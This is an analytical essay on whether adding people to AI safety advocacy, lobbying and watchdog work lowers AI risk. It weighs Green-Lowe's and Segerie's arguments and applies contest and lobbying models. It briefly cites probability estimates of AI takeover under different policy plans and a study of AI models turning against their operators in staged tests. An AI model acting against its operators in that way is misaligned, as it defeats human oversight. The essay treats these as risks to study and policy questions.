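# How the Scale of Advocacy and Watchdog Work Affects AI Safety

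## What the claim says and who does the work

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accident, deliberate misuse or the loss of human control over very capable systems. The field developed around research. A smaller group within it tries to change what governments and companies do by briefing legislators, organising protests, checking whether companies keep their promises, and going to court. They focus much of their attention on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

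Several people and organisations in the field think too few people do this work. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people in 2025, mainly in the UK, and concluded that public-facing advocacy was short of people. *AI safety advocacy*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leaders of the field named advocacy as the area with the fewest resources relative to its importance. A mid-2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, goes further, arguing that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Its author runs an advocacy think tank and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

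### The claim and its weaker relatives

These statements rest on the claim that having more people in advocacy and defence-oriented work makes AI safer, other things being equal (the technology, the public mood, the party in power). An ideal test would compare how much risk two countries ended up with if they were alike in everything except the number of people doing this work. Nobody can run that test, but evidence for the claim would still have to show that a difference in numbers caused a difference in outcomes.

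This claim is stronger than the claim that the work is worthwhile, though the two are easy to confuse. If ten advocates persuade a legislature to pass a good law, their work was worth doing, but an eleventh advocate might or might not have added anything.

It is also easy to confuse this claim with the claim that the field is small. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls the field "comically small" beside the climate movement, which is hard to dispute on headcount. But some fields are small because a few people can do most of what there is to do. A small field is more likely to have useful work left undone, but we can infer little from its size about whether that work would succeed if somebody took it up.

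To show that advocacy beats research, one would also need to know what an extra researcher achieves, which the claim itself does not require. A person could accept that more advocates make AI safer and still think that more researchers would do so faster.

The effect can also be negative. Legislators' staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting can make other groups lose access or credibility. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research on movements in democracies, notes that campaigners sometimes provoke repression or heavier policing.

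### What the terms cover

Advocacy means work that aims to influence decisions by governments, companies or voters. A typical task is explaining to a legislator what a bill on AI testing would require. This definition is broad, and others vary. BlueDot Impact includes public education and written policy recommendations. BetterEvaluation, summarising an article by Teles and Schmitt, includes journalism that promotes a cause and efforts to influence corporate decisions. US tax rules use the much narrower category of lobbying. *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) cites a finding that only 1.2 to 1.5 percent of organisations in the main US charity category reported lobbying expenses between 1989 and 1998. Advocacy in the broader sense was common among these organisations, so a count based on tax returns would miss most advocates.

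Andrews and Edwards define advocacy organisations as groups that make public-interest claims, for or against social change, that would conflict with other people's interests or values if they took effect. By this definition, advocates almost always have opponents, many of whom are advocates too. The claim about AI safety concerns only the people pushing for less risk.

Watchdog work means checking from outside whether AI companies follow laws and keep their promises, and publicising or reporting breaches. For example, a watchdog might compare a new model's safety report with the company's published safety policy and list every promised test that the report omits.

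Defence-oriented work is any work that aims to prevent or limit harm from AI rather than to advance AI. This broader category includes watchdog work, security, screening and incident response. For example, firms that make synthetic DNA can screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens, so that a customer who has used a chatbot to help design a virus still cannot buy the DNA needed to make it.

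A person who screens DNA orders lowers risk without changing anyone's mind, but getting every firm to screen takes persuasion. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites DNA screening as a fairly cheap, long-recommended measure that appeared in the US government's AI Action Plan and is still not mandatory. The claim therefore combines two mechanisms, persuading people who hold power and blocking harm directly, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

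Capacity means the staff, volunteers, money, skills and contacts that a group or field can use. Two groups with five employees each can differ greatly in capacity if one group's director used to work for the committee that will write the bill.

### From a briefing to a lower risk

Success can mean different things depending on where one looks for it. An imagined case shows the four levels at which one might measure it:

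1. Activity: an advocate briefs a state senator on how AI companies decide when to release a model.
2. Policy: the senator's bill becomes law, and developers must now have outside specialists test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
3. Company conduct: a developer adds the test to its release procedure, and holds one model back for two months while engineers fix what the testers found.
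4. Risk of harm: the released model is less useful to a would-be attacker, and the chance of an attack falls a little.

Briefing policymakers often does not lead to law. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviews articles from 68 political science and sociology journals that estimated the effects of both opinion and advocacy between 2000 and 2020, and finds that most often neither influenced policy. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its abstract leaves open whether the result is plausible. Where organised groups do have influence, it seems to come early in policymaking. *When Does Government Listen to the Public?* covers US federal politics from 1971 to 2001. In policy areas with more voluntary associations, presidents' State of the Union addresses tracked the public's priorities more closely, but the study found no such positive effect at later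 stages of policymaking.

That pattern is a reason to divide the policy level further, as Amenta and colleagues do, into getting an issue on the agenda, shaping the content of a bill, passing it and putting it into practice. A campaign can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. According to 80,000 Hours, the California senator behind SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, gave up a requirement for third-party audits to keep the bill moving. If the imagined senator had done the same with outside testing, the advocate would have won a law that did not subject the developer to any new test.

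A law can also fail to change what a company does. The regulator may never enforce it; *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* considers it entirely plausible that the European Union's AI Act will produce no meaningful penalties even for companies that plainly break it. A later government may undo the policy, as the Trump administration did when it rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Or the company may have run the test already, in which case the law records existing practice. (That can still be useful, since it makes the practice harder to drop.)

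The last link, from conduct to risk, is the hardest to observe. The specialists may test for the wrong thing, or a developer in another country may release an equally capable model without any test. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so a year without them is almost no evidence of whether the risk fell. Company ratings grade conduct and do not estimate the probability of harm. For example, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that scores developers' risk management, gave its best-placed company 35 percent and estimated that a company combining the best practices of all its rivals would reach 59 percent.

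The breaks compound. If each of the three links held half the time, one briefing in eight would end in a lower risk.

Some advocacy puts pressure on a company directly, without involving a legislature. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military targeting, and 80,000 Hours credits them with halting the work. The change was not permanent. Google has more recently announced that the US government may use its models for "all lawful purposes".

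### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the senator had decided to write the bill before the advocate's briefing. The law would still pass, the developer would still change its procedure, and the risk would still fall, but the briefing would have contributed nothing. The effect of advocacy work is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that work. Researchers on social movements often face this problem because, as Amenta and colleagues point out, the people a movement represents sometimes gain things that the movement did not cause.

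Marginal return is the change in outcome from adding one more person or dollar to those already at work. It can differ sharply from the effect of the whole effort. A campaign of a hundred people may win a law that would otherwise have failed, even though a hundred-and-first volunteer would add nothing. Another campaign may have achieved nothing because it needs one more good lobbyist to win a vote. Returns also need not fall steadily as people join. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers change their minds only after hearing the same message from several independent people. If that is right, the fourth briefing may have more effect than the first.

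Counts of meetings don't measure what advocacy achieved or what more of it would achieve. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. The count shows who met with officials, but not whether any official decided differently afterwards or what another dozen civil-society meetings would have done. Counts of signatures have the same problem. To know what the 3,000 names on the Google letter achieved, one would have to know what the company's executives would have done without the letter. To know the marginal return, one would have to know what they would have done with 2,900 names.

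Teles and Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, explain why even better-looking milestones can mislead. Funders like plans with interim goals, such as a set number of co-sponsors for a bill. But reaching a milestone such as a small early law can make the larger goal harder to reach, because it can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the volunteers and alert the opposition. Credit is also hard to divide, because no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. Teles and Schmitt compare the long American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which had similar strategies and large budgets. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the carbon cap never reached the Senate floor, and they suggest the difference may have been mainly luck.

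Published research cannot simply supply the missing comparison. Most of the studies that Amenta and colleagues reviewed are case studies of the largest movements, and they typically conclude that the movement influenced the outcome studied. At the time of the review, it was still unsettled how much movements matter in general. Studies of large movements are also a poor guide to what happens when a small one adds staff.

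### The types of group

Lobbying groups meet legislators and officials about particular bills. The youth-led organisation Encode AI and the Secure AI Project worked on SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

Protest groups organize street demonstrations and often ask participants to call or write to their representatives. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems and bars its members from illegal acts. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

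Policy institutes, or think tanks, produce analysis and draft proposals, and many take these to officials themselves. CeSIA in France is one.

Watchdogs check whether companies keep their commitments and publish what they find. The Midas Project has documented cases in which AI companies retreated from their safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index.

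Whistleblower supporters provide lawyers and money to employees who report dangers from inside a company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) runs a defence fund for this purpose.

Litigators sue, or file arguments in other people's cases, called amicus briefs. Encode AI filed one warning of weaker oversight when OpenAI sought to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

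Election committees spend money to help or defeat candidates. In the United States, many are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who do not share its "pro-AI agenda". Safety advocates therefore face well-funded opponents in elections as well as in legislatures.

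Some organisations fit more than one of these types, which makes it harder to count how many people do each kind of work. Encode AI lobbies and files briefs, for example, and LASST litigates and defends whistleblowers.

### Inside and outside

People in all these groups choose, roughly, between working within institutions and putting pressure on them from outside. Some experts take jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argue for caution there. Campaigners instead try to make the public care enough that politicians and executives feel they have to respond.

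Here "outside" covers any appeal to the public, including lawful, polite campaigning. Andrews and Edwards observe that political scientists often use "outsider tactics" this broadly, even for asking citizens to mail postcards to officials, while scholars of social movements usually reserve the term for disruption, threats or illegal acts.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in 2025, describes an AI safety movement that had worked largely behind the scenes. It links this approach to Biden's executive order and to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from leading companies to test models. Over the two years before the article, some activists had turned to protests and hunger strikes, including a week-long strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The shift has continued, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*,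 which argues for a broader public base, opens with a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

Inside work is also less visible than public campaigning. An engineer who persuades her manager to allow another week of testing may appear in no public record, while a protest by twenty people can make the evening news. A count of visible campaigning will therefore miss much of the inside work, including some that succeeded.

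## The case for moving more people into advocacy and monitoring, and the objections

Two of the fullest arguments for putting more people into advocacy come from directors of advocacy organisations. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws and was running out of money when he made his case in 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, runs the French think tank CeSIA. Both groups stood to gain from the change their directors wanted, and Green-Lowe put CAIP first in his list of groups that donors should fund generously. But both men know the work first-hand, and readers can check their reasoning for themselves.

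### Green-Lowe's staffing argument

Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, compares two kinds of work in AI governance, the field concerned with how laws and institutions should control AI: writing research papers, and taking proposals to decision-makers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are tempted to release models too early, because they keep most of the profit and bear little of the cost if a model does harm.
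2. Changing that incentive takes laws, lawsuits or other political pressure.
3. Research contributes only when somebody takes it to people who can apply that pressure.
4. A field should put more people on the task that directly achieves its goal than on tasks that support it.
5. So AI governance needs more advocates than researchers. By his count, the United States has more than three researchers for each advocate.

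The rule about central and supporting tasks is based on arithmetic. If better research makes every advocate 10 percent more effective, a field with a thousand advocates gains the equivalent of a hundred more, while a field with five gains the equivalent of half an advocate.

Green-Lowe also counts the steps between an idea and a law. A paper that surveys the risks of freely downloadable AI models doesn't lower those risks by itself. Someone has to apply it to a particular proposal, someone else has to draft the bill, an advocate has to take the bill to legislators, and the legislators have to pass it. He accepts that most ideas won't get that far. In a reply to a reader, he did not object to a field proposing five to ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but he did object to it spending five to ten times as long on proposing as on drafting.

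His evidence that advocates are what's missing is mostly his own experience in Washington. In December 2024, for example, he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, a fact he could share without any new research.

The staffing rule has exceptions. A fighter squadron has far more mechanics than pilots, because each flight takes many hours of maintenance. The right ratio depends on how much support each person in the central role needs, and on whether existing research already provides it. So a count of three researchers to one advocate can't show by itself that the field has too many researchers, and the stories about uninformed offices are better evidence.

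The claim that research works only through advocates is also too strong, because a company can adopt a technical safety method without any law. Green-Lowe agreed when a commenter raised this. He replied that industry would adopt most good technical ideas soon after their invention, and that he was comparing advocacy only with governance research. His argument is therefore not a reason for an engineer who studies deception in AI models to become a lobbyist.

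Many governance researchers brief officials themselves, but Green-Lowe argues that part-time advocates get little practice and can't maintain the relationships the work requires. He calculates that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half a professional's effectiveness, the ratio would stay close to three to one. The effectiveness figure is a guess, though. An official who wants to know how to test whether a model can help with bioweapons might learn more in an hour from someone who runs such tests than from a full-time lobbyist.

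### Segerie's political-will argument

Segerie starts from safety measures that companies and governments know about and don't apply, such as the screening of DNA orders. His argument has these steps:

1. Serious regulation based on known measures would remove much of the risk from AI.
2. Governments don't act because the people who make and enforce policy mostly don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
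3. Most of them don't believe it because nobody has discussed it with them seriously.
4. Advocates can hold those conversations, and more papers are no substitute.
5. So an extra unit of effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

He describes the task as moving each policymaker through four levels:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think AI poses a big problem.
- Level 1: is personally convinced of the catastrophic risks.
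- Level 2: actively works for safety.
- Level 3, the champion: works for safety even when isolated or at some cost.

Segerie wants a large share of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers to move up these levels. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. A commenter, Mass_Driver, proposed eight levels instead, with separate ones for agreeing in private, saying so in public and taking a first step. The finer scale would make it easier to spot politicians who agree with every advocate they meet but take no action.

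To show how rarely anyone raises the subject, Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter called cloud then used an AI model to check the submissions for meaning rather than exact words, and found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie went back to the relevant submissions and counted about nine that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. Far more organisations share the underlying worry than the word search suggested, although few name the worst outcomes.

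Some people have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported after an international summit in Delhi that policymakers there knew about AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) but dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replies that this calls for advocates who are independent of American companies. Others find the predictions implausible. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found a detailed scenario by safety researchers so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Lee doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power. Another meeting with an advocate is unlikely to change his mind without better evidence, which takes research to produce.

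Segerie's practice supports this point. He says he now uses a study of AI models that turned against their operators in staged tests in all his presentations to policymakers. Before the study appeared, he thought the field already had enough demonstrations of risk, but he now thinks he was wrong.

Segerie wants officials to hear the message repeatedly, and from independent people, because he thinks a single conversation achieves little. Even ten-minute doorstep talks by trained canvassers shift voters' attitudes only slightly, so he expects almost nothing from one half-hour with a minister's chief of staff. But a small effect from one meeting could also mean that meetings don't work very well, in which case ten of them would take ten times the effort and still achieve little. The research he cites on repetition concerns news coverage and advertising, which are fairly different from a private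 briefing.

### What political will would buy

Segerie takes his estimate of the stakes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, from the strongest political response to the weakest. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody tries. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent in Plan A, rising to 75 percent in Plan E.

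Segerie treats Plan D as roughly today's world and gives Greenblatt's figure for it as about 45 percent. A fall from 45 to 7 percent would remove 84 percent of the risk. Greenblatt has since commented under Segerie's post that he now expects a significantly smaller reduction, and that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan and how firmly they commit to it. His comment gives no number, so Segerie took one, about 19 percent for Plan A, from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt and others published in July 2026. That would make the reduction 58 percent, although Greenblatt noted that he had changed his definitions, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable.

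Both sets of figures are one researcher's judgement about very different worlds. The case for more advocates also depends on how much a larger advocacy field would raise the chance of getting from one world to the other, which neither set estimates. If, for illustration, a big expansion raised the chance of Plan A, in place of Plan D, by one percentage point, takeover risk would fall by 0.38 points on the original figures and 0.26 points on Segerie's revised ones.

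In 2025, however, Greenblatt concluded from his own numbers that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, through the staff and leaders of AI companies. He made raising political will the priority only in Plan E. Segerie objects that this framework treats political will as fixed, when advocates might be able to change it. The criticism is fair, but it still needs evidence that advocates can change political will.

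### An organised public

PauseAI and other protest groups argue that expert proposals fail without an organised public behind them. They reason that politicians act when they might otherwise lose office, and that a good briefing doesn't create that risk. Companies can also outspend safety groups many times over, so mobilising large numbers of committed voters is the only way safety groups could hope to match their influence.

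A former corporate lobbyist who now works on public-interest AI policy made a similar case in a comment under *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The former lobbyist wrote that American policymakers want money and votes, and that because the safety side will be outspent, it has to win votes. Another commenter, Juan, added that unelected officials still answer to people who need re-election.

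Segerie doubts that public concern reaches policymakers fast enough. CeSIA helped bring about a French video on superintelligence that drew five million views, yet he says CeSIA's concrete policy wins came from face-to-face meetings. Polls have shown for some time that most Americans support AI regulation, but the White House has largely not acted on it. He gives more credit to individual legislators who cared a great deal, such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York.

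These examples are evidence against relying on public opinion, but they do little to weaken PauseAI's claim. People who watch a video or answer a pollster have not organised, so a legislator has little reason to fear them. PauseAI wants people who will phone, turn up and vote on the issue. By this argument, the number of people matters more directly than it does for expert briefings, because a legislator may learn little from a tenth expert but notice a thousandth caller. One commenter estimated that if all of the roughly 10,000 members of BlueDot Impact's online community called their representatives, and a quarter of them were American, each member of the House would get about six calls. That might prompt an office to look into the subject, but it wouldn't make a member fear losing their seat.

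### Outside checks on companies

These arguments are mainly about persuasion, but Segerie makes a separate case for monitoring in his replies to commenters. He argues that third-party tests and incident reports produce the evidence that would show whether current safety measures are enough. Companies have little reason to publish data that could justify restrictions on them, so the law has to require them to.

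If he is right, watchdogs and lobbyists need each other. Even a watchdog with fifty analysts can't compare a company's conduct with its promises if the company discloses neither, and a disclosure law achieves little if nobody reads the disclosures.

### Whether to wait

Even people who accept all this might think the field should do more research, or find more experienced staff, before it expands. Green-Lowe answers that people learn advocacy by doing it and by getting to know legislators. He estimates that, on an optimistic view, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might have led to working rules by October 2027. Without that support, new groups might need three years to build a movement, and rules would begin to change companies' behaviour some time in 2030.

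He mentions forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 as a reason to hurry. If those forecasts are right, though, a campaign that gets results in 2030 would be too late, and the work inside companies that Greenblatt favours looks better. The timetable would be a much stronger reason to expand immediately if superintelligence were ten years away.

Others would wait for an accident or a frightening new capability to persuade people, which Segerie calls perhaps the strongest objection to his view. He grants that Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew governments' attention to AI-assisted hacking in 2026, may have raised political awareness of that danger more than every civil-society group combined. But the officials he met afterwards didn't look beyond hacking, or asked whether the whole thing was hype. Following Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, he argues that an event changes people's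 minds only if they already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. If he is right, advocates would have to do their work before the event.

The Mythos episode is weak evidence for Segerie's theory. It moved officials on one risk and not on others, as the theory predicts, but we would also expect this if officials simply responded to immediate dangers, regardless of how many briefings they had received.

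### Unsettled policies

Advocates in a larger field also need to know what to ask for. Green-Lowe thinks the basic requests are safe. In his view, a company should have to consult someone with a reason to object, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with whistleblower protection, before it releases a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimates that the policies CAIP championed would cost about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. He compares this with a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any chance that a law makes things worse.

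Dean Ball objects that a bias towards action will lock in bad rules, and that the US government is too incompetent and self-serving for anything beyond light regulation. Segerie replies that their real disagreement is about the size of the danger. He argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of bad rules. This should persuade only people who share his estimate, and even they need some reason to think that the rules would lower the risk. A commenter called Jonas argued that systems that keep learning after release may make today's tests obsolete, so a campaign to require those tests could do harm. Segerie answers that testing is how people would find out that the methods had begun to fail.

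Even people who take powerful AI seriously disagree about advocates' most ambitious requests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a review of the scenario that Greenblatt helped produce, argues that trying to follow the scenario's plan would defeat its authors' own goals and destroy things the reviewer values. This objection is a bigger problem for advocates of an international agreement to slow AI development than for advocates of whistleblower protection.

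### Partisanship and opposition

Advocacy can also make a neutral issue partisan. Green-Lowe thinks ordinary care prevents this: about four hours of training for each advocate, sponsors from both parties for each bill, and a mix of Republicans and Democrats on the staff. A commenter replied that the issue had already become partisan for a different reason. Advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and its adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. If this is right, training advocates to use neutral language would not have prevented the opposition, because it was a reaction to the proposals being adopted.

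Green-Lowe conceded part of the point, calling it careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. He agreed with another commenter, John, that the opposition might not last, since some congressional Republicans by then supported protection for AI whistleblowers. Segerie responds to the same worry by saying that AI policy is already partisan, which is little comfort because it could become more so.

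Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics, argues that if even California won't enact a fairly minimal AI safety bill, lawmakers elsewhere may conclude that the case for such laws is weak. Green-Lowe replies that any bill will attract opponents. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have been employed even without an AI safety campaign. A bill is therefore very unlikely to escape their notice, but this doesn't answer Leicht's point about what other lawmakers infer from a defeat.

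Richard Ngo has suggested that advocacy can also backfire when advocates raise the alarm without concrete proposals, because the people they alarm may respond by racing to build AI themselves. He gives the founding of OpenAI as an example. Segerie partly agrees, but answers that the field now has clear proposals to offer. His answer depends on new advocates making those proposals, which may be hard to ensure if the field expands quickly.

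### Fast growth and duplicate groups

Green-Lowe would double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group, hire through professional recruiters and train new advocates and managers quickly. One objection is that this would bring in people who embarrass the field. He replies that anyone who stays calm, listens and is polite will avoid doing harm. But CAIP itself hired some people who did not suit their jobs and had to restructure, and it closed later in 2025 when its money ran out. More money might have improved its recruitment, as he argues, but it would also have let the group make the same mistakes on a larger scale.

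Segerie also thinks that being known purely for advocacy can hurt a group's credibility. He says such groups can get only so far with international institutions, which invite CeSIA partly because it looks like a serious technical organisation. He would have some groups work inside these institutions while others campaign outside. But insiders may say less to protect their access, and adding more groups that do this would not inform more officials about catastrophic risk. For example, about ten civil-society groups left specific risks out of a joint submission they drafted for an international consultation, though most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. Segerie refused to sign the submission for CeSIA, but CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website, which he now considers a mistake.

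Donors may also wonder why they should pay several groups to do one job. Segerie's answer is again the value of independent voices, and he adds that when someone has told him an institution is "already covered", it has sometimes had only a single talk from one person. But the groups have to be independent in fact, because officials may treat five groups with the same funders and talking points as one. Groups that do think for themselves tend to ask for different things, and Segerie complains that safety advocates already do so while industry lobbyists unite behind less regulation. He admires the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons for getting hundreds of organisations to make one demand. By that standard, an extra group is worth funding if it makes the same request as the others and has its own standing with some audience, as a trade union or a veterans' association might. A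 new group that takes a new request to the same officials may leave them less sure what the field wants.

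## Models of what an additional person adds

An extra advocate could be decisive, useless or harmful, depending on how advocacy produces its results. Economists and political scientists have modeled several of these possibilities with formulas that give very different marginal returns for the same new recruit. The inputs below are illustrative, apart from one rough count of staff, so they show how each formula behaves but can't be used to forecast what a real campaign would achieve.

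### A contest with opponents

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described two rivals who bid for a political favour, with the higher bidder more likely to win but not certain to. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, give his formula, which for *a* advocates and *b* opposing lobbyists becomes:

chance that the advocates win = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

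The exponent *r* measures how much numbers matter. If it is close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss. If it is 1, each side's chance equals its share of all the people involved. As it rises further, the larger side wins more and more reliably. Suppose 600 lobbyists oppose a bill:

| r | Chance with 60 advocates | Chance with 120 advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
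| 2 | 1.0% | 3.8% |

When *r* is 1, the 61st advocate adds 0.14 percentage points and later recruits add steadily less. When *r* is 2, each recruit adds more than the one before until there are about 346 advocates, at which point their chance is 25 percent. A field that hired ten more people when *r* is 2 would see almost no change, and might wrongly conclude that the number of advocates doesn't matter.

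In these figures, the opposition stays at 600 lobbyists. If it doubled to 1,200 along with the advocates, the advocates' chance would return to 9.1 percent (or 1.0 percent when *r* is 2), because only the ratio between the sides matters. The opposition might also react less strongly. In Tullock's game, each side spends until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected prize. If 600 lobbyists were the opposition's best reply to 60 advocates under that rule, with *r* at 1, its best reply to 120 would be about 813. The advocates' chance would then be 12.9 percent, so the reaction would cancel half of their gain from doubling.

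People in laboratory experiments respond to these incentives, at least roughly. In an experiment that Baye and colleagues re-examine, players competing for an $8 prize spent an average of $2.24 each when *r* was 1, close to the predicted $2, and $3.34 when *r* was 3.

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews many variants of the formula. One gives extra weight to a side with a natural advantage, such as having the truth on its side in a trial. If *r* is 1 and each advocate counts for two lobbyists, 60 advocates have a 16.7 percent chance, the same as 120 ordinary advocates, so a field could improve its odds by training people as well as by hiring them. Another variant allows a stalemate. A stalemate over a new law usually means it doesn't pass, so the advocates have to win outright.

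The odds may depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than the ratio. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* analyses contests of this kind. If both sides doubled in such a contest, the gap would grow from 540 people to 1,080 and the advocates' odds would fall.

Records of many bills could in principle settle this. If advocates did worse whenever industry hired more lobbyists, but no worse when both sides grew in proportion, the ratio version would fit. But Jia and colleagues explain that effort is hard to measure and changes during a contest. They describe a study of professional basketball that left out games with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters, since teams often rest their best players once a game is decided. Similarly, companies may hire the most lobbyists when a bill looks likely to pass, which could lead a careless analyst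 to conclude that opposition helps bills.

### Help for legislators who already agree

Contest formulas assume that the two sides are competing to influence the same decision-makers. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that most lobbying doesn't work this way. They note that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to change minds. Lobbyists don't seem to be buying votes either. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups could win a vote on a 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions, a price they suggest is implausibly low.

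In one model, lobbyists give their allies free labour. A legislator who wants an AI testing law also wants progress on housing and schools, and her staff can't do everything. A lobbyist who specialises in AI can write the analysis, draft an amendment and find out which colleagues are undecided. The legislator then makes more progress on a goal she already had.

Some of this help goes to other work. In the simplest version of the model, an office that spends a tenth of its effort on AI turns ten hours of free help into one extra hour on AI and nine on everything else. An office that spends six tenths of its effort on AI turns the same help into six extra hours on AI. Less of the help goes to other work if the legislator has to contribute something herself, for example by telling an assistant to drop other tasks and work on the lobbyist's amendment. So Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to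 concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with the most power to move a bill, such as committee leaders. They also expect public-interest groups to get access even without money to spend on elections, because their help is useful.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, the value of another lobbyist depends on whether any allied legislator needs more help. If five legislators care about AI and each has all the help they can use, another lobbyist adds little until a sixth takes an interest. This fits poorly with Segerie's plan to win over hundreds of policymakers, because in this model lobbyists mostly leave uncommitted legislators alone. But Hall and Deardorff allow that public campaigns could create allies. They expect pressure from constituents to make allies work harder and opponents less active, and to win over some legislators in the middle.

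Opponents matter here too, since companies can pay for far more help for their allies than safety groups can. But they can't take away the help a safety group gives its own allies, so an extra advocate would still achieve something even if industry hired ten more lobbyists.

Roll-call votes are a poor test of Hall and Deardorff's account. Legislators' actions before a vote would be better evidence. If legislators friendly to a safety group introduced more amendments and asked harder questions at hearings after the group hired staff, while other legislators' positions stayed the same, that would favour the account.

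### Votes and other thresholds

Extra amendments to a bill don't become law if the bill fails. In a chamber of 100 members where a bill needs 51 votes, an advocate who wins it one more vote changes the result only if it already has exactly 50. If it has 40, the extra vote still leaves it ten short.

Nobody knows the count in advance, so the value of one more vote is the chance that it will be decisive. Suppose an advocate secures one member's vote, and each of the other 99 members is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. The secured vote then decides the outcome about 8 percent of the time. If the others each have a 40 percent chance of voting yes, that falls to about 0.9 percent. A fairly small drop in general support makes the same piece of persuasion about nine times less valuable. (Real legislators vote in party blocs, so the independence assumption is generous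 to the bill's chances of a close finish in some chambers and too harsh in others.)

Hall and Deardorff think that persuading undecided legislators makes sense when the legislator doesn't care much about the issue, a public vote will probably settle it, and the result is in doubt. They add that these conditions seldom all hold at once, because so much lawmaking happens in committee or behind the scenes.

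Thresholds make a field's track record hard to interpret. Ten campaigns might fail and an eleventh with a similar staff might win a major law, but neither result would show how much a typical recruit adds. Margins are more informative than results. If AI safety bills often failed by one or two votes, or because a single committee chair hesitated, there would be good reason to think a few more people could have helped pass some of them. Bills that lose by 30 votes would need a change in public opinion or in the membership of the legislature, which a few more briefings wouldn't bring about.

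### Dividing staff between research and advocacy

So far the models ignore where the new advocates come from. If they come from research, the field loses something too. A common formula from economics can represent the trade-off, with *R* researchers and *A* advocates:

impact = R^α × A^β

The weights α and β measure how much research and advocacy matter, respectively. Moving one person from research to advocacy loses about α/R of the field's impact and gains about β/A. Impact is highest when the two are equal, which happens when R/A = α/β. If the weights are equal, the best split is half and half.

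For the American field, take 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, counted as full-time equivalents (two half-time employees make one). That matches the ratio of about 3.6 to 1 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The effect of an even split depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on research | Weight on advocacy | Best split (researchers / advocates) | Effect of moving to an even split |
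|---|---|---|---|
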